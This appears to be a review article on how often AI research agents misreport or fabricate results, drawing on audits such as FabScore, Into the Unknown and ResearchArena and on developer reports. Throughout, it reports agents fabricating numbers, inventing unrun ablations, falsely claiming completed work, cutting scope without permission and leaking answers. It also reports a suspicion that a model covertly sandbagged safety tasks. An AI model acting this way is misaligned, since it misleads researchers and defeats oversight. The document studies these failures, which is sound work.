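*FabScore*, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, is a finer measure that two of the MLR-Bench researchers later helped develop. A coding agent first lists every numerical result in a paper's tables and results sections, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a claim. It then reads the code and any stored logs to settle the claims it can, and runs the relevant experiments for the rest. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts.

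Chen and colleagues applied this method to 144 papers, which contained 6,978 claims.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Code or a rerun supports the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files | The agent finds no relevant code | 28.8%, together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | The agent finds some code but can't reach a conclusion | (see above) |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those the paper describes | 1.4% |
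| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from what the code produced | 3.0% |

The last three verdicts add up to the headline rate of 21.2%, or about 1,480 claims. A claim with several faults is labeled by the fault that comes earliest in the workflow, so a wrong number from a wrong procedure counts as experiment fabrication.

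Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, so an honest bug counts the same as an invented number. Of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, 24.0% came from an incorrect formula or metric, and 18.8% from code that ran its steps differently from the paper's description. Many of these may be ordinary programming errors, which also occur in papers written by humans.

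The largest group, 44.6%, is harder to excuse because the agent had replaced part of the experiment with simulated values or with numbers typed directly into the code. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. Its evaluation script didn't count any attempts and instead added random noise to 0.85. The ± 4.5% looked like variation between runs but came from that noise. Of the 99 data fabrications, 64.6% used made-up data in place of the real datasets that the papers described.

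These two groups come closest to fabrication in the narrow sense of invented numbers. Together they contain about 590 claims, or 40% of those FabScore labels fabricated and 8% of all claims. The estimate is rough because a language model sorted the cases by cause.

Most of the 206 result fabrications conflicted with the agent's own logs. One paper reported an effect of about 10 percentage points where the results file recorded 2.2. The auditing agent found no file that supported the larger number, so the agent that wrote the paper had not copied it from another experiment.

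Six AI researchers checked the claims that FabScore had flagged in 30 of the papers, with two researchers judging each claim. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. Nobody searched those papers for fabrications that FabScore had missed, because that would have taken too much work.

The same test suggests that the audit missed many mismatches. Chen and colleagues tried both Claude Code and Codex on the 30 papers. Claude Code flagged the 142 fabrications that the researchers confirmed, while Codex flagged 337 claims, of which they confirmed 270. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, Claude Code found little more than half of the mismatches. The researchers used it for the full audit because it made fewer false accusations. The true rate of mismatches in the 144 papers is therefore probably well above 21.2%.

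### Differences between sources

The audited papers came from one conference and three automated systems. The conference was Agents4Science 2025, where each submission had an AI system as its main author, with some human involvement. The systems were the 2024 version of The AI Scientist; MLR-Agent, which came with MLR-Bench; and FARS, a 2026 system from the company Analemma.

| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims unverifiable | Claims fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
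|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

FabScore couldn't check most of the claims in the accepted conference papers, which is the main reason their share of fabricated claims looks much lower than that of the rejected papers. Among the claims it could settle, it classified 37% of those in accepted papers as fabricated, compared with 64% in rejected papers. The accepted papers also had about 90 claims each, twice as many as the FARS papers, so they had more chances to contain at least one error.

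About half of MLR-Agent's papers contained fabricated claims, and about half of all its claims were fabricated. Nearly every claim in an affected paper must therefore have been fabricated, unless those papers were much longer than the rest, so a reader would learn a lot from checking a few claims per paper. In the accepted conference papers, an affected paper had about 18 fabricated claims among many more that were sound or unverifiable, and a quick check could easily miss them.

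FabScore can't detect selective reporting, because the best result from many runs still matches the code and gets the verdict "verified". The reruns in Epoch AI's InnovationEval would probably have passed this check.

### Follow-up papers on open scientific problems

The papers in FabScore's sample came from older agents or from systems that chose their own topics. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine recent agents problems chosen by scientists. Ten researchers, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers, nearly all of them their own. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate before its answer became useless. Another was to replace the hand-designed description of an atom's surroundings used in simulations of metals with a learned one.

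Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed list of requirements. It had to produce a new paper with code and logs. Agents had no time limit, and if one stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times so that it could review and improve its work. Each of the nine agents attempted every problem once, producing 135 submissions.

A submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity required that the paper contain no invented or untraceable results. Completeness required that the submission include all the required files and records. Sufficiency required that it reach the scientific standard set by the researcher who proposed the problem. Each condition had many specific criteria, and a submission had to satisfy all of them. An LLM judge running GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met if at least three of the four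 gradings marked it as met.

No submission met all three conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. The agents differed greatly.

| Model | Papers meeting every integrity criterion (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of them | Share of integrity criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
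| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

Failing a paper for one missed criterion is a strict standard. An agent that met each of 20 independent criteria 95% of the time would meet all of them in only 36% of its papers. This helps explain why only four of Claude Opus 5.5's papers passed, although it met 90.4% of the criteria. It doesn't explain why six agents had no passing papers, because none of their 90 papers met even 90% of the criteria.

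The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. In 85 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed the agent had completed work that it had not done. Less often, agents used held-out data during development (23 submissions), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21), or misreported baseline results (15). Only two submissions presented numbers typed into the code as if an experiment had computed them. This was the most common fault in FabScore's older sample, so recent agents may be more likely to run a real experiment and then describe it wrongly. However, the two audits classified faults differently, so this change is uncertain.

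One of Claude Fable 5's projects shows how a false claim of completeness can arise. The plan was to test four families of mathematical functions, called kernels, at two values of a parameter, 6 and 7, but the launch script included them only at 7. Fable then wrote a program to check whether all the runs had finished, and this program took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan. It reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although Fable had never scheduled the four runs at 6. Fable relied on the same program in later reviews, so the gap remained.

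Nothing in this sequence suggests an intention to deceive. Fable had written both the plan and the launch script that contradicted it, but it never compared the two. Every logged run was genuine, and a reader who traced a number in the paper to its run would not have noticed that anything was missing. To find the gap, a reader had to compare the logs with the original plan.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient checking of this kind in 58. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement and noted the failure or moved on instead of trying to fix it. In 21, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission.

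The figure of 114 overstates how many papers contained deliberate falsehoods. The integrity criteria required every number in a paper to trace to a log entry, so an agent could fail by keeping poor records of a real experiment. The published fault categories account for at most two of GPT-6 Astra's four failures, so the reasons for the others are unclear.

Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded its own papers and came first. In a test on 52 submissions, its four gradings agreed on whether a paper passed the integrity condition 86.5% of the time, but consistent grades can still be biased. Lee and colleagues also showed three of the agents' papers on each problem to one of the original paper's authors. The automated grades agreed with all 41 of these experts' remarks about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the experts commented on scientific goals and quality and did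 not audit the logs, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the integrity verdicts were right.

Most of the problems are in computational physics, chemistry and materials science. Lee and colleagues classify only three of the 15 original papers as scientific machine learning. Agents may make fewer mistakes in ordinary machine learning, where they have seen far more example code, so the failure rate may not apply there.

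### Weak science and untrue reporting

A paper can accurately report a badly designed experiment, or contain invented results for a well-designed one. These faults need different remedies, but a single quality score combines them.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 117 papers written by three agents. They gave the agents short guidelines and 13 computer science topics, from computer vision to operating systems. Each agent wrote three papers per topic and chose its own questions and methods, in a set-up called ResearchArena. The guidelines told agents to match every number to the results files and not to invent results. Two of the authors then inspected each paper together with its code and logs.

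They describe three failure modes. The first, fabricated results, covers numbers that don't match the output, components or settings that don't match the code, and false references. The second is the underpowered experiment, such as one that uses a single small dataset when the claim needs several, or a single seed when results vary by chance. The third is a mismatch between plan and execution, such as an ablation the agent planned but never ran.

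| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match its code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Plan not carried out | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |

Codex had by far the most accurate papers, but many of its experiments were too small to establish much. It often said so, once in a title that included the phrase "12-Item Executable Pilot". Claude Code ran more substantial studies but misreported them more often, sometimes inventing results after an experiment had failed. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time on its projects and did worst on all four kinds of fault. It also had the worst record among the seven models in Yang and colleagues' tests with impossible tasks.

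Kimi Code's papers suggest that agents are more likely to report false results when they plan work they can't carry out. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the fabrications in their sample to agents taking shortcuts when an idea was too complex to implement. But ambitious plans can't be the whole cause, because Claude Code planned nearly twice as many experiments as Codex and carried out its plans slightly more often.

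False references are a less serious fault than the table may suggest, because the count includes errors such as a wrong year, which don't mislead readers about an experiment. Zhang and colleagues counted a citation as false if the work didn't exist, the author list was invented, or the bibliographic details were wrong.

None of the 117 papers, including the accurate ones, reached the standard of a leading conference. A larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), used an agent as judge to classify failures in 800 research projects carried out by eight combinations of model and harness. All eight shared the core failure patterns, but their fabrication rates varied substantially. Weak research therefore seems to be a general limitation of current agents, while false reporting depends much more on the particular system.

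The clearest case of honest but weak research comes from the Princeton experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers by human researchers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agent couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The papers' authors reviewed the agent's work, and they knew the questions far better than an ordinary referee would.

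One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tabular data was built to handle. The original authors rejected both of the agent's papers without hesitation.

In the second project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the human paper, called this generalization from a handful of failures a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had run the tests and accurately reported that they failed, so a check of its numbers would have found nothing wrong. An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had raised the same objection, but the agent mostly answered such criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a better test.

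Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusions more attractive. It began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In one project, it ran a rival method with the same training budget, and the comparison overturned the paper's main claim. In the other, a repeat experiment seemed to reverse a negative finding, which would have made the paper more exciting, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the study, seven of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agent would search for favourable analyses or select favourable results.

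On five occasions during the work, a subagent (a helper to which the main agent had delegated a task) invented or misrepresented results. The main agent discovered all five, and none reached the final draft. Its instructions specifically required it to double-check its subagents' work, and without that requirement the papers might have been less accurate.

David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, wrote that its results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", which complicates the favourable verdict on honesty. An agent can disclose every experiment and still shape its analysis around results it has already seen, and a search for hidden or altered results won't reveal this. The study is also very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself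 without human help. That might make them judge the quality of the research more harshly, but it gives them no obvious reason to overlook dishonesty.

More computing power has done little to fix either problem. When Zhang and colleagues repeated Codex's machine learning projects on eight H100 processors instead of a single, less powerful one, the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. In the shadow evaluations, the agent spent less than half of its budget for model use. Lee and colleagues found that an agent was no more likely to meet the integrity criteria on the problems it spent longer on.

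### Whether newer models report more faithfully

*Into the Unknown* provides the best evidence of improvement across successive models, because it tested models from the same developer with the same harness, problems and judge. None of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers met at least 90% of the integrity criteria, while nine of Claude Opus 5.5's did. If the two models were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. The judge came from a rival developer, so a preference for its own developer's models can't explain the gain.

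The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is less certain. Eleven of Astra's papers met the strict standard, compared with six of Sol's, but two equally reliable agents would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. Astra was also the judge, and it might follow records more easily when they are kept the way it keeps its own.

Newer models are not always more accurate. Claude Opus 5 met a smaller share of the integrity criteria than the older Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also recent models, produced no papers that passed.

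Comparing figures from different audits can be misleading. In ResearchArena, 5% of the papers by GPT-5.4 failed to match their code or results. In *Into the Unknown*, 60% of the papers by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed on integrity. The difference is more likely due to Sol's harder scientific problems, additional criteria and stricter record-keeping rules than to a decline in the reliability of OpenAI's models.

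Audits of the same model can reach different conclusions about its honesty. Lee and colleagues' judge found a mismatch between paper and code in all 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8, and false claims of completed work in nine. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in the two final papers they obtained from the same model. They used a different harness and told the main agent to check its helpers' work, which may have prevented some errors. They also looked for a narrower problem, results hidden or distorted to support a more attractive conclusion, so an accidental mismatch that Lee and colleagues' judge would flag might not count as misreporting in their audit.

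The trend over time in FabScore's sample is equally hard to interpret. The share of fabricated claims rose from 13.9% for the 2024 AI Scientist to 50.9% for the 2025 MLR-Agent, then fell to 0.4% for FARS in 2026. Chen and colleagues note that The AI Scientist worked from fixed datasets and human-written code, which left less room for error, whereas MLR-Agent had to write its own code for open-ended questions. They suggest that FARS did better because it used more advanced models and a more elaborate design.

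That design could account for much of the difference. According to *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the system accepts only projects it can run without human help on a fixed computing budget. It breaks each project into small steps, and a separate agent compares the plan for each step with the original proposal before the work begins. Ordinary software then checks that the expected output exists. A project whose idea fails can still become a paper, which weakens the incentive to invent a success.

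Volunteers reviewed 140 of the 166 papers from FARS's first public deployment, and Tang and colleagues still list integrity issues among the recurring faults. FabScore's low figure comes from 30 papers and covers only whether numbers match the code. Researchers would have to run the same system with older and newer models to find out how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the design.

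## Reports from people who build and use research agents

Auditors start from a finished paper, so they usually miss mistakes that someone corrected or edited out earlier. People who run research agents see these mistakes as they happen, and they also see projects that never became papers.

### A twelve-week society of 936 agents

The largest account of this kind is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint. Its lead authors are Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing scientific papers. בליזובסקי (2026), in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*, reports that the experiment, in which 936 AI agents ran their own scientific community, lasted from mid-August to November.

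*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project that began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, and left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The 936 agents posted 936 studies to a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they had created. Most experiments trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough that others could rerun the experiments. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from.

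In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of announcing a result. These corrections show that agents can find and admit their own errors without a person prompting them each time. But the number of corrections is a poor measure of the number of errors, because it excludes mistakes that nobody noticed and mistakes that agents caught before announcing a result.

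The agents also had less reason than usual to exaggerate, because the community came to credit negative results as much as positive ones. Agents then cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

Some agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the reported numbers were copied correctly and came from saved files. It is weaker evidence that the findings were true, because recomputing a faulty experiment's results from its output files would reproduce them too.

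### What agents found when they read and ran the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal in which agents served as editors and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. When the referees had to stop because their computing credit had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each:

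- a program that was meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the very functions it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The last fault would probably survive an audit that only recomputes results from saved files, because the files would already contain the corrected answers.

The editor posted a warning, and about 100 seconds later another agent checked its submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant. Three submissions are a tiny sample, but if only a fifth of the journal's submissions had such faults, the chance that three picked at random would all have them is less than 1%.

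Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of the 16 drafts that hid it, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed it as a limitation. Their objection was therefore almost no help in telling the two kinds of draft apart.

A guest editor then tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by turning them into scripts and running these on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned a study's headline conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but an author who dismissed every minor criticism could have missed one that overturned the study's conclusion. Several criticisms may concern the same study, so these percentages are not the share of studies that were wrong.

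Agents that check one another may also make the same mistakes, since many ran on the same family of models. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team entered a protein-design competition with separate agents for coordinating, carrying out and reviewing the work. The reviewing agent helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

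### Errors of interpretation

The most common remaining errors were misinterpretations of the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported a non-significant result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a bird classifier has a true accuracy of 84% and a new one has 86%, and an agent tests each on a different set of 200 photographs. The standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the test would miss the improvement about nine times in ten. An agent that then writes "the method has no effect" has drawn a false conclusion from correctly reported numbers.

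Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, a service returned thousands of error messages because the agents were sending it too many requests, and they plotted these errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions.

These errors are hard to reconcile with the study's most widely reported finding. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) presents the agents' research as more rigorous than humans' research. The comparison covered 202 agent studies and matched human preprints, with the authors' names removed. On a 10-point scale, the agents' work scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 2.08 higher for how well its claims fitted its evidence. But the raters were two Gemini models that read only the text. In the same project, the researchers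 tested 21 text-only judges, and all of them failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled. The raters may have been influenced more by the papers' careful tone than by how carefully the research was done.

The agents' advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Scores for papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from scores for the human papers. If the ratings are sound, they are better evidence for that process than for research agents in general.

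Humans and agents also made different kinds of claims. In continual learning, which is about teaching a model new things without it forgetting old ones, 76% of 166 published human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 11% of the agents' 125 studies. Most of the agents' other studies diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves. Claims to have beaten a baseline are the most vulnerable to lucky seeds and weak comparisons, so the agents had fewer opportunities to inflate their results.

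### False gains and invented experiments in Jr. AI Scientist

Developers of individual systems have described those systems' failures in more detail. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that started from a published paper and its code. The system had to propose an improvement, experiment until it beat the original method, and write a new paper. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to write code and text.

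The system could make up to 50 attempts to beat the baseline and stopped at the first success, which makes a lucky result more likely. If none of its changes had any effect, and the baseline and each attempt had one independent noisy score, the probability that at least one attempt would beat the baseline is 50/51, or 98%. Real attempts are variations on one another, so the true probability would be lower. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have found some of its improvements by chance.

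Other gains came from faulty code. One of the original papers was about recognising images outside a set of known categories. In the bird example, the program would have to flag photographs that show none of the 20 species. Code in this field usually processes test images in batches that contain either only known categories or only unknown ones. The agent often wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the whole batch. Because all the images in a batch have the same correct answer, those statistics reveal it. This raises the method's overall score, but the gain would disappear if the images arrived in a random order.

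This is leakage, although the agent never opened a label file. Miyai and colleagues say a specialist would notice it immediately, and they expect the problem to persist as coding agents improve. This is plausible because the mistake comes from not knowing a convention of the field. However, they tested only one coding agent, and a newer model may know the convention or examine the test program before using it.

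When an automated reviewer criticized a paper for having too few ablations, the system's writing agent often added ablations that nobody had run, and the paper's review score went up. The AI Scientist had similarly made up tables when its instructions required ablations.

To stop the agent from inventing data, Miyai and colleagues told it not to and gave it a clear, structured summary of every experiment and its results. The summary was particularly important, because the agent still tended to invent results when it had the instruction but too little information. Software that converted the ablation results directly into tables also greatly reduced copying errors.

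These measures did not solve the problem. Miyai and colleagues compared three finished papers with their code and results, and found that two described additional experiments that were never run. Two described patterns that their figures did not support. One described a method step that was optional in the code and never switched on. The invented experiments tended to appear in the ablations and analysis, which readers check less carefully than the main results.

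### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine learning idea from proposal to paper, three of which failed. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled planning and evaluation, and Claude Code ran the experiments and did the writing.

In one case, the agent was supposed to build a planner that searches through a tree of possible future actions. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code treated the slow training as a bug and replaced the search with a simpler, standard technique, but kept the program's original name. A paper based on it would have described a method that the code did not contain. The system's own evaluation agent caught the substitution and called the name a misnomer.

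The agent also ran the experiment with only one seed. The test was so easy that both the new method and the baseline almost never failed, so the scores could not show which was better.

In another attempt, the agent tried to improve a program that learns from rewards. While rewriting the baseline, it replaced the real rewards with zeros, so the part of the program that estimates future rewards had nothing to learn from. Another line of code prevented the proposed improvement from affecting the part it was meant to train. The baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made any comparison with it worthless. The evaluation agent also rejected this experiment.

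In the remaining failed attempt, the agent tried to fit a complicated experiment into a single file and wrote a simplified version. It admitted this in code comments, describing the program in one of them as a quick skeleton. Such a comment helps only if whoever writes the paper reads it. Trehan and Chopra found that agents often declared success because they relied on earlier summaries instead of the raw logs, so an optimistic summary at one stage became the evidence for the next.

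The fourth attempt produced a paper that Agents4Science accepted. The agents had tested a way to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), found that it failed, and changed the project into a study of why. The paper reports this negative result honestly, but partly because people intervened. The agents did not flag some degenerate outputs until a person stepped in, and early drafts understated the study's limitations. Trehan and Chopra spent one of two rounds of editing on toning down optimistic claims. A reader of the published paper would therefore underestimate how much the agents tended to exaggerate.

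Trehan and Chopra suspect that this optimism comes from training that rewards models for being agreeable, but they did not test this. That explanation also doesn't account for the substituted method or the missing rewards, which look more like attempts to get difficult code to run.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Developers can describe failures that no experimenter would have thought to plant, such as the one involving batch statistics. They can often explain how a failure arose, because they know what the system was supposed to do. They can rarely say how common it is, because they choose which cases to describe.

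Selection biases the Jr. AI Scientist report in both directions. Its risk section collects failures, so a reader who treated them as typical would be too pessimistic. Miyai and colleagues checked only three of 18 papers in detail, where the 18 included six for each original paper. An author who knew the field had picked these three as the best-looking after examining the text, results and code. The share of papers with invented experiments was therefore probably higher among the other 15. Two of those had received better scores from an automated reviewer than the paper chosen in their place, but they contained more false numbers and claims.

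Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that they tried only four ideas, did not test their design changes separately, and identified the failures by observation, so they do not estimate how often each failure occurs. They also chose the fourth idea because it seemed the most likely to succeed.

Developers can only report errors that someone notices, and whether anyone notices can depend on how the records are arranged. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an audit of claims from three systems, including its own, that had worked on the same astronomical dataset. Its developers were therefore partly judging competitors. A report by Kosmos, one of the other two systems, gave the dataset's coverage in the i-band, a colour filter used in telescopes, as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors caught the error. The trace log contained the true figure, but the dataset summary only pointed to another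 file that contained it.

Developers could estimate rates if they decided in advance how many projects to run, then published all of them and disclosed any human help. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes suitable records. Its agent commits each plan before the experiments that use it and logs every input from a person, in files that allow additions but no deletions. Such records would make it much harder to leave out a failed project or a person's corrections.

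### Research agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies have the most experience with research agents, and they can measure how agents perform on ordinary tasks rather than rely on memorable examples. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI measures how much coding agents speed up its research and where they still struggle.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of how often agents complete tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves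 them to users.

Monitoring a run is partly a reporting task, since a researcher may use the agent's findings to decide whether to stop an expensive experiment. Agents are strong at monitoring, but about one task in five still failed or needed human help. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, so even a low failure rate can mean many failed tasks.

These figures do not measure how often agents misreport their results. They count an agent that says it could not finish a task as a failure, just like one that misleads users by presenting broken code as complete. The figures also depend on how the company judges success and estimates how long a task would take a human. Outsiders cannot check those judgements without the underlying tasks and logs, much of which companies keep private.

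### Suspected underperformance on safety research

Agents may also put less effort into some tasks than others without saying so. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI publication Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that the model was sabotaging safety tasks it disliked.

This is one researcher's suspicion, and it doesn't show how often the model does this, or whether it does so at all. OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report released with the model, contains extensive test results suggesting that Astra is better aligned than earlier models. But OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Researchers warned that a misaligned model might therefore lead OpenAI to draw false conclusions from its tests of how well it can monitor the model.

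A poor attempt presented as a real one can lead a researcher to a false conclusion, usually one that is too pessimistic, whereas an open refusal makes it clear that nobody has done the work. Suppose a new method for detecting deception works well, but an agent implements it badly and reports that it fails. The low score comes from a real run, and fresh test data would give a similar result. Someone would have to examine the implementation or repeat the work independently to discover that the method was never tested fairly.

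## What reviewers can detect from a paper and from its logs

Conference reviewers read the paper and sometimes look at the code, but they rarely see a trace log. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing an LLM auditor's verdicts when it had only the paper with its verdicts when it also had the logs and code.

### The same auditor with and without the records

The auditor ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025. It looked for the four faults that Luo and colleagues had tested for in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 projects by these systems, half with the fault and half without. The auditor received a list of warning signs for one fault and had to answer yes or no to whether the fault was present, with evidence.

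With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. With the logs and code it was right 74% of the time. Luo and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged projects that are really flawed) with recall (the share of flawed projects that the auditor flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Half the projects in this sample were flawed. With the records, the auditor caught 78.3% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound ones, so its precision was 78.3 / (78.3 + 30.0), or 72%, and its F1 was 0.75. With the paper alone, its F1 was 0.48. An auditor that flagged every project without reading it would score 0.67, so 0.75 is less impressive than the comparison with 0.48 suggests.

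| Fault | Flawed projects caught, paper only | Flawed projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, paper only | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Leakage | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selecting results afterwards | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

Leakage detection improved most, since an auditor can see in the code which data a program trained on. Luo and colleagues had to plant cases of leakage because the two systems had produced few or none. They changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers, so an auditor who saw only the paper probably had no evidence of the leak. The improvement is therefore partly a result of the study's design, although a real leak might not leave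 any trace in the text either.

Selective reporting was the hardest fault to detect. The auditor missed a third of the cases even though it could compare the paper with the logs of all attempted experiments. For benchmarks, it flagged most of the flawed projects but also 42% of the sound ones, perhaps because deciding whether a benchmark is too easy takes judgement.

Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements. The value for benchmark choice looks too low, since a standard test on 200 projects per setting gives about 0.002, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. A stronger model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the auditor in this test was checking for a known fault, and a real one would have to consider many.

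### What 74% means when few papers are flawed

The 74% applies to a sample in which half the projects are flawed. Suppose a venue receives 1,000 papers and 50 have the fault. The auditor would catch 39 of these but would also flag 285 sound papers, so only 12% of its flags would be correct. If 200 papers had the fault, 39% of its flags would be correct.

Running several checks makes false alarms more common. If a venue ran all four checks on a paper with none of these faults, and the errors were independent, at least one check would flag it 77% of the time. A flag from an auditor like this isn't enough to justify rejecting a paper, but it can help a venue decide which papers to examine more closely. In the example with 50 flawed papers, 1.6% of the unflagged papers would be flawed, compared with 5% of all submissions.

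The flags would more often be correct among papers known to come from agents, because audits have found faults in a large share of those papers. A venue would first have to know which papers came from agents.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, tested reviewers on the extreme case of machine learning papers written without any experiments. An agent running GPT-5 wrote the papers, invented data, drew figures from it and used presentation techniques to make the papers more convincing. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed each paper. They saw only the text and could not run code, and no people took part.

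The published abstract of Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gives acceptance rates of up to 18%, but the longer preprint gives up to 82.0%, which matches its tables. The two numbers add up to 100, so one could be a rejection rate reported by mistake, but the results may also have changed between versions.

The difference matters because the study compares fabricated papers with real ones. Jiang and colleagues calibrated the reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 and set one pass mark to match that conference's acceptance rate of 32%. In the preprint, between 32 and 67% of the fabricated papers reached this mark, depending on the technique, so they did at least as well as real submissions. The 82.0% figure is for a slightly lower mark. If the true maximum is 18%, the reviewers favoured real papers but still passed some fabricated ones.

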